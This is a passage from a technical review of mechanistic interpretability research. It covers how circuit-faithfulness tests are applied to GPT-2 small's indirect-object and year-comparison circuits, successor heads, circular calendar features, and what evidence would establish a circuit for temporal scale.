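Later work has found similar problems. In *CircuitKIT*, three search methods produced circuits for the indirect object task that all scored a perfect 1.000 in a patching test, but scored 0.883, 0.698 and 0.217 when the researchers set everything outside the circuits to zero. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected edges, could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

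Some results hold across ablation methods. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating the key heads reduced its accuracy on this altered addition to 0% and restored ordinary addition, whether the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros, averages or values from another prompt. Such agreement is much better evidence than a high score from one method.

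### Testing published circuits against chance

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing how other subgraphs would do. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests. Three of the tests are deliberately strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs. The researchers allowed a margin of 10 percentage points.
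- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's performance should no longer vary with the full model's performance from one input to the next.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should change the score more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

Shi and colleagues applied these tests to six circuits. Two came from Tracr models, and earlier researchers had found the other four in trained transformers.

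| Circuit | Model | Inputs on which the circuit beat the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | Tracr | Identical by design | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Two-layer toy model | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Four-layer toy model | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Identifying indirect objects | GPT-2 small | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
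| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

It is unclear whether the documentation circuit passes the minimality test. The main text reports that it does, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges were significant.

The equivalence test is very demanding, since a circuit that did even slightly worse than the model on every input would fail. Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it seems, because it means only that the test found no difference or dependence. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss one.

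The discovered circuits did better on two more flexible tests. To test sufficiency, the researchers compared each circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random subgraphs. Both GPT-2 small circuits were significantly more faithful than random subgraphs containing 90% of the model's edges, but a random subgraph of that size is still likely to lack an edge that the task requires. To test partial necessity, they compared removing the circuit with removing a random subgraph of the same size from the rest of the model. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage, but the documentation circuit no longer passed when the random edges could come from anywhere in the model.

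The damage from removing a circuit was an unreliable measure by itself. When the researchers used replacement values from another prompt, removing either GPT-2 small circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. They could also delete about half the edges in the year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. The circuits were therefore far from random, but they were not the exact, self-contained mechanisms that the strict tests require.

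### Further evidence for a concept circuit

Passing these tests would be evidence of a circuit for one task. A circuit for a concept such as time scale needs further evidence, starting with fair comparisons, such as with random sets of components of the same size. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a six-head circuit in a 16-head transformer that classifies sprays of particles. The circuit scored 0.953 on a measure where 0.5 is chance, but 200 random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, and eight of them scored at least as high as the circuit.

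The random subgraphs used as controls should also resemble the circuit. MLP layers often matter more than single attention heads, so a circuit with many MLP layers would easily beat a random set of heads. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses random controls that match the circuit in size, layer and type of layer.

Even matched controls can be too easy to beat, because the researcher searched for the best circuit but not for the best random set. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) addresses this by shuffling the labels within each pair of prompts and repeating the whole search. A circuit is convincing only if it outperforms the circuits the same search finds in the shuffled data.

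The prompts also need controls for wording. A model could infer the temporal scale of "I will eat lunch now" from the word "now" alone. Better tests would use sentences without time words, such as "I will boil an egg" and "I will raise a child", and sentences whose time words suggest the wrong scale, such as "After ten years of waiting, I will eat lunch". Numbers can mislead as well, since 90 seconds is shorter than two years even though 90 is the larger number. If the circuit fails on these prompts while the full model succeeds, the circuit probably tracks vocabulary rather than temporal scale.

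Researchers should then test the same circuit on new tasks and subjects without searching for a new one. General-purpose components would also transfer, so transfer is good evidence only if the circuit is also selective. Ablating it should damage judgements about time scale much more than judgements about unrelated properties, such as grammar or sentiment. Physical size would be an especially useful comparison because a circuit that handles both size and duration may represent magnitude in general.

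It may be hard to find a circuit that is both selective and consistent. When Li and Subramani built circuits from single MLP neurons instead of whole components, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits. But the neurons that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. For whole components, the share was 78% to 89%, depending on the search method. A time-scale circuit made of neurons might be specific to time scale but differ from sentence to sentence. A circuit made of heads and MLP layers might be more stable but also serve many other purposes.

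### Predicting new interventions

To show that a circuit computes time scale, researchers must specify the algorithm it carries out as well as list its components. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides a general standard for deciding whether an algorithm accurately describes a network. Researchers write the algorithm as a set of variables and match each variable to part of the network. If the description is right, changing a variable in the algorithm should have the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network.

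The usual experiment is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a prediction for each result. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) calls the input that the model runs on the base, and the input that supplies the patched values the source. Let *V* be a variable in algorithm *A*, and let *Z* be the matching part of model *M*. For a base *b* and a source *s*, the prediction is

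$$M(b;\, Z \leftarrow Z(s)) = A(b;\, V \leftarrow V(s))$$

The share of input pairs for which this holds is the interchange intervention accuracy.

For example, suppose a model estimates how long an activity takes and then compares the estimate with a limit in the question. The base is "Does boiling an egg take longer than a day?" and the source is "Does renovating a house take longer than ten years?" The right answer to both is no. If *Z* holds the estimated duration, copying its value from the source into the base should make the model compare a renovation with one day and answer yes. If *Z* holds only the final answer, the model should still answer no, so the experiment can distinguish between these two cases.

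A good description should also predict when nothing will change. If two activities take about the same time, swapping their values of *Z* should not change the answer, even if one activity concerns building and the other concerns study. Causal scrubbing, a strict test that Miller and colleagues describe, applies this idea throughout a circuit by replacing activations with others that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that even part of this test was much harder to satisfy than a test with average activations, although the models had been trained to have simple circuits.

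High interchange accuracy would be strong evidence that a model implements an algorithm, but not necessarily that it does so in a small circuit, because Geiger and colleagues allow a variable in the algorithm to correspond to a feature spread over many neurons.

### A checklist for time scale

| Test | Result that would support a circuit | Explanation it would help rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | A probe works on new sentences and subjects | The activations contain no general information about time scale |
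| Faithfulness | The circuit alone reproduces the behaviour on most prompts, under several ablation methods | The score depends on one method or on averaging |
| Completeness | The circuit and the model respond alike when researchers remove parts of the circuit | The circuit lacks backups |
| Minimality | Every component matters in some condition, and no group is unnecessary | The circuit contains idle or cancelling parts |
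| Matched controls | The circuit beats similar random subgraphs and repeated searches on shuffled data | Many subgraphs would do as well |
| Vocabulary | The circuit works when time words are absent or misleading | The circuit tracks particular words |
| Transfer | The same circuit works on new tasks and subjects | The circuit belongs to one task |
| Selectivity | Ablation damages judgements of time scale far more than other judgements | The components are general-purpose |
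| Prediction | An explicit algorithm predicts the results of new interventions | The components affect the answer without representing time scale |

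## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild*, a 2022 paper from Redwood Research, describes a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to finish prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the main wrong answer is "John", the subject. This became one of the most studied tasks in circuit research, and later researchers have tested the circuit in many ways that the paper did not.

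### From the repeated name to the answer

The proposed algorithm finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the remaining one. The circuit's attention heads fall into seven groups. Researchers number heads by layer and then by position within the layer, both starting from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

| Group | Heads | Where they act |
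|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | The word after the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" |

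At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. The induction heads identify the same position indirectly. Previous-token heads have already recorded at "went" that the preceding word was "John", so the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went". In other text, induction heads help a model continue a repeated sequence by predicting that the word that came next last time will come next again. Here, later heads use their output to locate the first "John".

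This information then has to reach the final "to", where the model produces its answer. At this position, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy the information. Their output changes the name-mover heads' queries, which determine where those heads attend. The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the logit of the name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues found these groups by working backwards from the output with path patching, then checked the groups' roles separately. For example, they calculated what a name mover would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

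They also tested what information the S-inhibition heads pass on. It could be the repeated name itself, or the position of its first occurrence. The researchers replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that differed in the name, the position or both. The resulting logit difference was approximately

$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

*P* is 1 if the position information is unchanged and −1 if it points to the other name. *T* is 1 if the heads carry the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. If only the position is reversed, the formula gives −1.32, so the model should now prefer "John". The measured value was −0.99.

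This is better evidence for the algorithm than ablation alone, because changing the information made the model prefer a specific wrong answer. But the researchers fitted the formula to the same six results it describes, so it is not an independent prediction.

The two negative name movers lower the logit of the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads protect the model from overconfidence. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that head 10.7 has a more general function. When earlier components predict a word that is already in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", this makes the model less likely to repeat "love" and more likely to choose "war". Copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. In the indirect object task, the word being copied is the correct answer,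 so the same function makes performance worse, which shows that a head's role in a task circuit can be a side effect of what it does elsewhere.

### How the circuit scored

Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The circuit's logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the model's. The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads (18%), but only at the positions where each head acts, which amounts to 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

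Both percentages leave out the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues kept intact. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little damage, but removing all of these later layers together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit therefore explains how attention heads route information about names, but it can't perform the task without other parts of the model.

All 26 heads passed the minimality test, some of them narrowly. Their effects ranged from about 1% of the model's logit difference, for two of the backup heads, to about 37%, for a duplicate-token head.

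Completeness was a bigger problem. A simpler 13-head version left out the backup heads, the negative heads and three heads with less clear attention patterns. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, which made it more faithful than the 26-head circuit. But when the researchers ablated random sets of heads or whole groups, the simpler circuit lost far more of its performance than the model did. The 26-head circuit failed only on sets chosen to make it fail, where the gap between the circuit and the model reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them.

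### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the backups when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching on the damaged model and found other heads that now contributed to the answer. They kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2%, a threshold they called arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers.

McDougall and colleagues later explained part of this recovery. The negative heads suppress "Mary" because the name movers predict it, so they suppress it less when the name movers are removed. This accounted for 39% of the compensation. Backup heads instead attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, so removing the name movers makes them attend to it more.

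Wang and colleagues suspected that backups result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Ablating one attention layer often made a later one contribute more to the answer.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect for individual heads on ordinary text. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found such compensation in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied widely from one word to the next. Perhaps 30% of it needed no backup head, because it came from the model's final normalisation step. Ablating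 a head tends to shrink the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up whatever remains.

Compensation makes ablation alone a poor test of necessity. A reader who saw only the 5% drop would think the name movers hardly matter, although they contribute most directly to the right answer in the intact model.

Whether a circuit is complete without the backup heads depends partly on how "circuit" is defined. Most backups contribute little in normal use and could be left out, unless the circuit must also predict how the model responds to ablation. Because backups may compensate for an ablated head, a researcher who ablates a candidate head for temporal scale and sees little change should also measure the head's direct effect in the intact model.

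### Prompts the circuit was not built from

If GPT-2 small uses this algorithm, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. This supports the claim that the model relies on repetition, and suggests that the circuit responds more to which name is repeated than to who receives something, even though the task is named after a grammatical role.

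Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on similar prompts.

| Times "Mary" appears | Model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit did better than the model when both names were repeated, though it should have done poorly. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The original circuit lets the duplicate-token heads receive information only from the second "John", because no other name is repeated in the original prompts. Ablating everything else kept information about the repeated "Mary" from reaching these heads, so the circuit suppressed "John" every time.

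They then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. All 26 heads reappeared, with 10 extra edges when "Mary" appeared twice and 20 when it appeared three times. These circuits recovered 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference, respectively. The heads therefore generalised well, but the rule of discarding repeated names doesn't explain why the model predicts one repeated name over another. Part of the answer may be head 2.2, which tends to favour whichever name came first.

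*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) also found failures on ordinary prompts by searching for the sentences on which the circuit's predictions differed most from the model's. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, so components outside the circuit may respond to romantic contexts. The test was harsh because the replacement activations could come from sentences with a different place and object as well as different names.

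Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, examined the model's mistakes. When they replaced the ablated activations with average values, the circuit chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Adding 63 head-position pairs to the circuit raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% in a new sample, and reduced agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit therefore explains GPT-2 small's correct answers much better than its errors. A time-scale circuit could have the same weakness if researchers tested it only on sentences that the model judged correctly.

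### Reuse in other models and tasks

The algorithm appears in other models too. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied the Pythia models, which were released with checkpoints from throughout training. The algorithm stayed broadly the same across model sizes and during training, even when different heads took over its steps. Unlike in GPT-2 small, copy suppression helped the Pythia models, because it mainly lowered the logit of the wrong name.

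Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether GPT-2 medium uses the same heads for the indirect object task and a colour task. In the colour task, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. Of the 32 heads most important to either task, 25 were important to both. The main difference was that inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the wrong name in the indirect object task, while three other heads direct them towards the right object in the colour task.

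GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Merullo and colleagues forced its three inhibition heads and one negative head to attend to the wrong colours, as the indirect object algorithm would require. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the name movers attended less to the wrong colours. This intervention required knowing the right answers, so it tested the mechanism but was not a practical fix. The result is stronger evidence of reuse than the 78% overlap, since circuits for barely related tasks can also share many components.

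Merullo and colleagues found essentially no overlap between the indirect object circuit and the circuit GPT-2 small uses to choose a later year. Even when circuits share heads, those heads may carry different information. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) reports that circuits for the indirect object task in different languages shared components, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language.

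The indirect object and colour tasks both involve selecting a word from the prompt and copying it. Two tasks about time could likewise share heads because they require the same kind of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* describes this problem in its comparison of two tasks. Both required a yes or no, so the heads they shared might have handled the answer rather than the evidence.

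### Why time scale is a harder target

The indirect object task is unusually simple to analyse. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a transformer with one layer and two heads can solve a version reduced to bare symbols. In the original sentences, every name is a single token, so one logit difference measures the model's choice. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) lists single-token answers and templates that vary in controlled ways among its reasons for using the task. A question about time scale, by contrast, might have several acceptable answers, such as "soon", "an hour" or "a few minutes", and some wrong answers are much closer to correct than others.

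The task also has an exact counterfactual, since changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses the right answer and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. Time scale has no equivalent swap. Changing the activity also changes the subject matter, and if only a time word changes, the model can rely on that word.

An indirect object prompt already contains its answer, so attention heads can find and copy it, and researchers can check where each head attends. The time scale of raising a child has to come from the model's knowledge, which may depend heavily on the MLP layers that Wang and colleagues left intact. Offering the model two possible durations would restore the single-token answer and clear contrast of the indirect object task. But the model would then have to select and copy one of them, and a search might mainly find the heads that copy it.

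## Comparing years and naming the next day in GPT-2 small

Two of the first circuits that researchers described in GPT-2 small involve time. One completes a sentence about the year a war ended, and the other names the day after a given day. Both use attention head 9.1, and researchers later found heads that behave like it in much larger models.

### Choosing a later year

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should finish with a two-digit number greater than 32. They used 120 nouns for things that have a duration, including "siege", "marriage" and "dynasty". They left out years such as 1700 that the model reads as one token, because it would not normally predict the last two digits of such a year separately.

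Since many answers are right, the logit difference between two tokens would be a poor measure. Hanna and colleagues instead added up the probabilities $p_y$ of all later end years and subtracted those of the rest:

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > s} p_y - \sum_{y \le s} p_y$$

Here *s* is the last two digits of the start year. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%, where 100% is perfect. A model that always answered "99" would also do well, so the researchers also checked whether probability rises just after the start year. On average, the year after the start year was 6 percentage points more likely than the year before it.

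For the corrupted prompts, they changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. They then used path patching to work backwards from the output, and found a circuit of seven heads and four MLP layers:

1. Heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1 attend from the end of the sentence to the last two digits of the start year and copy them to the end.
2. MLP layer 8 processes this information, mostly for the benefit of the later MLP layers. Patching its direct route to the output lowered performance by 14%, and patching its routes through later layers lowered it by 39%.
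3. MLP layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year. MLP layer 11 raises roughly the next 50 years.

The researchers identified these roles with the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the model's final matrix to show which tokens it favours. The neurons in MLP layer 10 make the comparison only in combination. Each neuron favours a fixed pattern of years, and the start year determines how strongly. Together, the ten most important of the layer's 3,072 neurons roughly compute greater-than, and including more neurons improves the approximation.

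When only the circuit received the original sentence and the rest of the model received the corrupted one, the probability difference was 72.7%, or about 89% of the full model's. When only the circuit received the corrupted sentence, the difference fell to −36.6%. This is good evidence that the model compares years mainly through these components, although tests by Shi and colleagues showed that many of the circuit's edges are unnecessary.

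Hanna and colleagues also found that the start years lay in order along a curve in the activations entering the MLP layers, but the model did not depend much on this ordering. Removing the dimensions that contained the curve made little difference to performance. Erasing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' outputs lowered the score only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

### Where the year circuit transfers

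The researchers next tried prompts with the same kind of answer. The table gives the percentage of performance that the original circuit recovered.

| Prompt | GPT-2 small's answer | Components used |
|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | Later years | Original circuit (98.8%) |
| A price range that starts at 1732 dollars | Higher prices | Original circuit (88.9%) |
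| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | Higher numbers | Original circuit (67.8%), or 90.3% with one more MLP layer and two more heads |
| "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" | Later years, which is wrong | Original circuit |
| "The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7" | Higher numbers, which is wrong | Original circuit |
| "1732 is smaller than 17" | Always 32, which is wrong | Other components |

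The price result shows that the circuit isn't specific to dates. The errors show that it isn't a general ability to compare numbers either, since it operates in sentences that require an earlier year but not in one that explicitly requires a larger number. Hanna and colleagues place it between memorisation and general mathematical ability. They could not rule out that the MLP layers simply store a list of later years for each start year.

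### Goodfire's replication

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, revisits the greater-than task with cross-layer transcoders. Goodfire trained transcoders with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and drew an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". It then varied the start year across about 100 prompts to see which answers the most influential features promoted.

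Several features favour larger numbers. The one that contributed most to the answer "18" is in layer 8. In ordinary text, it activates on the larger years in passages full of dates, including a year in Roman numerals. Goodfire also found features that Hanna and colleagues had not reported. One favours even numbers after an odd start year and also activates on the "and" in "pros and cons". Another favours multiples of five.

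The comparison was less clear than in the original study. The layer 8 feature strongly favoured numbers above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it would support 62 even when the start year was 1790. Another feature contributed only when the start year ended in 11, which looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A third favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire suggests that selecting features from several prompts might have given a clearer picture.

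The analysis covered only features at the end of the sentence, so it did not trace how information about the start year gets there. The scores estimate each feature's direct contribution and were not measured by intervening on the model. The replication therefore supports the claim that late layers contain features for larger numbers, but it is weak evidence for the rest of the circuit.

### The day after Monday

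Gould, Ho and colleagues applied the logit lens to every head in GPT-2 small on seven prompts like "If today is Monday, tomorrow is", one for each day of the week. They found that head 9.1 was the only one to score the correct next day above the other six days on all seven prompts. Head 10.3 mostly copies the current day.

They then built a minimal circuit in which the day's token passes through MLP layer 0, heads 9.1 and 10.3 and MLP layer 9, then goes straight to the output. MLP layer 9 lowers the logit of the current day, which head 10.3 tends to raise too far. This circuit named the next day correctly for all seven days. It also named the next month for 11 of the 12 months, although they had not used months to find it. Its only error was "Aug" instead of "August". A simpler version gave the next number correctly for 83 of the numbers from 1 to 100.

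These results are incomplete because the researchers set both heads' attention by hand to fall only on the day. In the intact model, head 9.1 gives the day only 21% of its attention and most of the rest to the marker at the start of the text. So the minimal circuit explains how "Monday" becomes "Tuesday" once the head attends to "Monday", but not what directs the head there. The word "tomorrow" seems to be partly responsible. Adding five times its output vector to the residual stream after layer 8 raised the head's attention to the day to 59%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to 3%.

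The two heads also needed three heads from layer 8 when the researchers replaced activations in the rest of the model with averages. Without those three, other signals obscured the two heads' contributions. The small circuit did well on the number task even though the full model did badly. The circuit shows what these components can do in isolation, which may differ from what they do in the full model.

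Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, tested the same head in more natural conditions, using prompts with longer sequences. One prompt gave three people's birth months as February, March and April, then stopped just before a fourth person's. The corrupted prompts replaced the sequence with members of the same type in random order, so the search targeted order rather than the topic of months. Removing head 9.1 from the circuit lowered performance by 35% for numerals, 28% for number words and 43% for months. Head 4.4, which detects neighbouring members of a sequence, and head 7.11, which carries information about them to the end of the prompt, also mattered for all three. Lan and colleagues found a similar shared subgraph in Llama-2-7B.

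Ablating MLP layer 9 lowered performance by more than 90%. Lan and colleagues propose that this layer calculates the next item, while Gould, Ho and colleagues concluded that it suppresses the current one. The ablation cannot show which is right, because Lan and colleagues measured performance as the next item's logit minus the current item's, and the layer could increase that score by raising the next item's logit or by lowering the current item's.

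### Successor heads in larger models

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for heads like 9.1 in other models. They calculated what a head would write if it attended only to a given token *t*:

$$W_U W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E\,t)$$

The matrix $W_E$ turns the token into a vector, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP layer, $W_{OV}$ maps the head's input to its output, and $W_U$ converts that output into logits. The head succeeds on "Monday" if "Tuesday" has a higher logit than every other day. A head counts as a successor head if it succeeds on more than half of the tokens in eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters.

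Such heads appeared in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though GPT-2 Large had no head above the threshold.

Most of the detailed work concerned head 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B. Gould and colleagues proposed that the model represents a token such as "February" as the sum of two vectors, one for its position in the sequence (second) and one for the type of sequence (months). They trained two linear maps to separate these parts, then combined the position from one token with the type from another. The combined vector represented the expected token in every held-out test. From these combined vectors, the head produced the right successor for 90% of the held-out pairs, but for only 12.5% of combinations whose position came from a Roman numeral, a type of sequence left out of the training.

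Gould and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to find ten features that correspond to the last digit of a token's position in its sequence. The feature for 2 is present in "2", "32", "172", "second", "twelve" and "February". Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head output "eighth", as if the input had been "seventh". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for numbers from 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They failed for days of the week and letters, which the head also increments, so the shared digit features do not explain how it increments every sequence.

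Edits to a smaller digit usually failed because successor heads also favour later tokens in the sequence over earlier ones. This bias plausibly links them to the year circuit, where head 9.1 helps the model choose a later year even though the answer need not be the next year.

Successor heads also matter in ordinary text. In 64 prompts that continued a numbered list, head 12.0 always contributed more than any other head to the right number. The same head also helps to complete acronyms, so even this unusually clear component has more than one function.

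### Circles of days and months

Days of the week and months repeat in a cycle, and GPT-2 small's activations reflect this. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar sparse autoencoder features in the model and found groups whose activations form circles, with the days or months in calendar order. Years of the 20th century also formed a circle.

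GPT-2 small hardly benefits from these circles when it has to count forward through days or months. It correctly answered 8 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and 10 of 144 on a similar task with months. Guessing among the valid answers would give about 7 and 12. Although the model can name the day after Monday, and the full circle of days can be read from its activations, it can't reliably name the day two days after Monday.

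Engels and colleagues turned to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which got 125 and 143 of the 144 month questions right. For weekdays, they fitted a probe that maps the activations for day *a* to a point on a circle:

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{7}\right)$$

They then moved this point to the position of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching in the whole layer from a prompt about the other day, so the model can get the day named in the prompt from the circle alone. The experiment didn't test whether the model then finds the answer by rotating around the circle.

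*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested it in Llama-3.1-8B and found ordinary addition instead. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. The sum forms in layer 18, and the circle for the answer appears at that position only in layers 22 to 25.

Several circular features, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, represent the sum. For 14, the feature with period 2 indicates an even number and the one with period 10 indicates a last digit of 4. Ablating 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP neurons in layer 18, lowered accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the layer's other neurons lowered it only to 86%. The neurons that matter for months and weekdays are subsets of these 28.

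Feucht and colleagues also patched between tasks. They predicted that copying the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months would produce "February", and on such patches the model gave the predicted month about as often as it normally answers month questions correctly. Patching in the other direction produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. This is strong evidence for the addition step, although how the model turns 14 into February remains unexplained. Engels and colleagues' result still holds for the day or month named in the question, but their circle is an input to the calculation, which happens elsewhere, at least in this model.

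### Is there time between the days?

If the weekday circle represented continuous time, points between Monday and Tuesday would stand for times of day. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small. Clock times moved a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts.

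They also steered the model on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (about one minute). Steering by the same amount in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely separately from the circle. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle is better understood as seven separate states than as a continuous scale, though weekdays are naturally discrete and other quantities may differ.

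### Order without duration

All of these mechanisms operate on closed sets of tokens that have a fixed order. A successor head maps Monday to Tuesday, January to February, and A to B in the same way, as a move of one place, even though the first step spans a day and the second a month. The digit feature for 2 likewise appears in "February" and "second" but does not indicate duration. These components generalize because they leave out the units that a representation of temporal scale would have to include.

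A circuit like greater-than could still contribute to judgements about temporal scale if other components turned "boil an egg" and "raise a child" into magnitudes it could compare. But ablating that circuit would also damage comparisons of prices, so it would fail a test of selectivity for time. None of these tasks requires the harder step of inferring a magnitude from an activity, because the prompt always supplies the number, day or month.

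The noun is the one cue about duration in the greater-than sentences. Hanna and colleagues noticed that the probability of an end year drops once it is 15 to 20 years after the start year, and suggested that GPT-2 small may have learned how long wars and dynasties usually last. Their method could not show which components are responsible. The metric counts a three-year war and a sixty-year war as equally correct, and the corrupted sentence keeps the same noun, so patching cancels out whatever the noun contributes. Goodfire also expects longer-lasting nouns to favour later years, but left the question for future work.

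Researchers could address this with a small change to the experiment, keeping the start year fixed, swapping "siege" for "dynasty" and measuring how far the average predicted end year moves. If the prediction moved reliably, patching between the two sentences would locate components that respond to how long such events last, in a model and task that researchers already understand well.

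## Whether different circuits can explain the same behaviour

If two research teams found different circuits for time scale in the same model, one team might be wrong, or both circuits might fit the evidence equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could determine a single value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to explanations of neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if no incompatible explanation meets the same standards.

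### Two circuits for XOR

The logical function XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Suppose that a network computes it with four hidden units, each of which outputs 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise:

- A: at least one input is 1
- B: both inputs are 1
- C: only the first input is 1
- D: only the second input is 1

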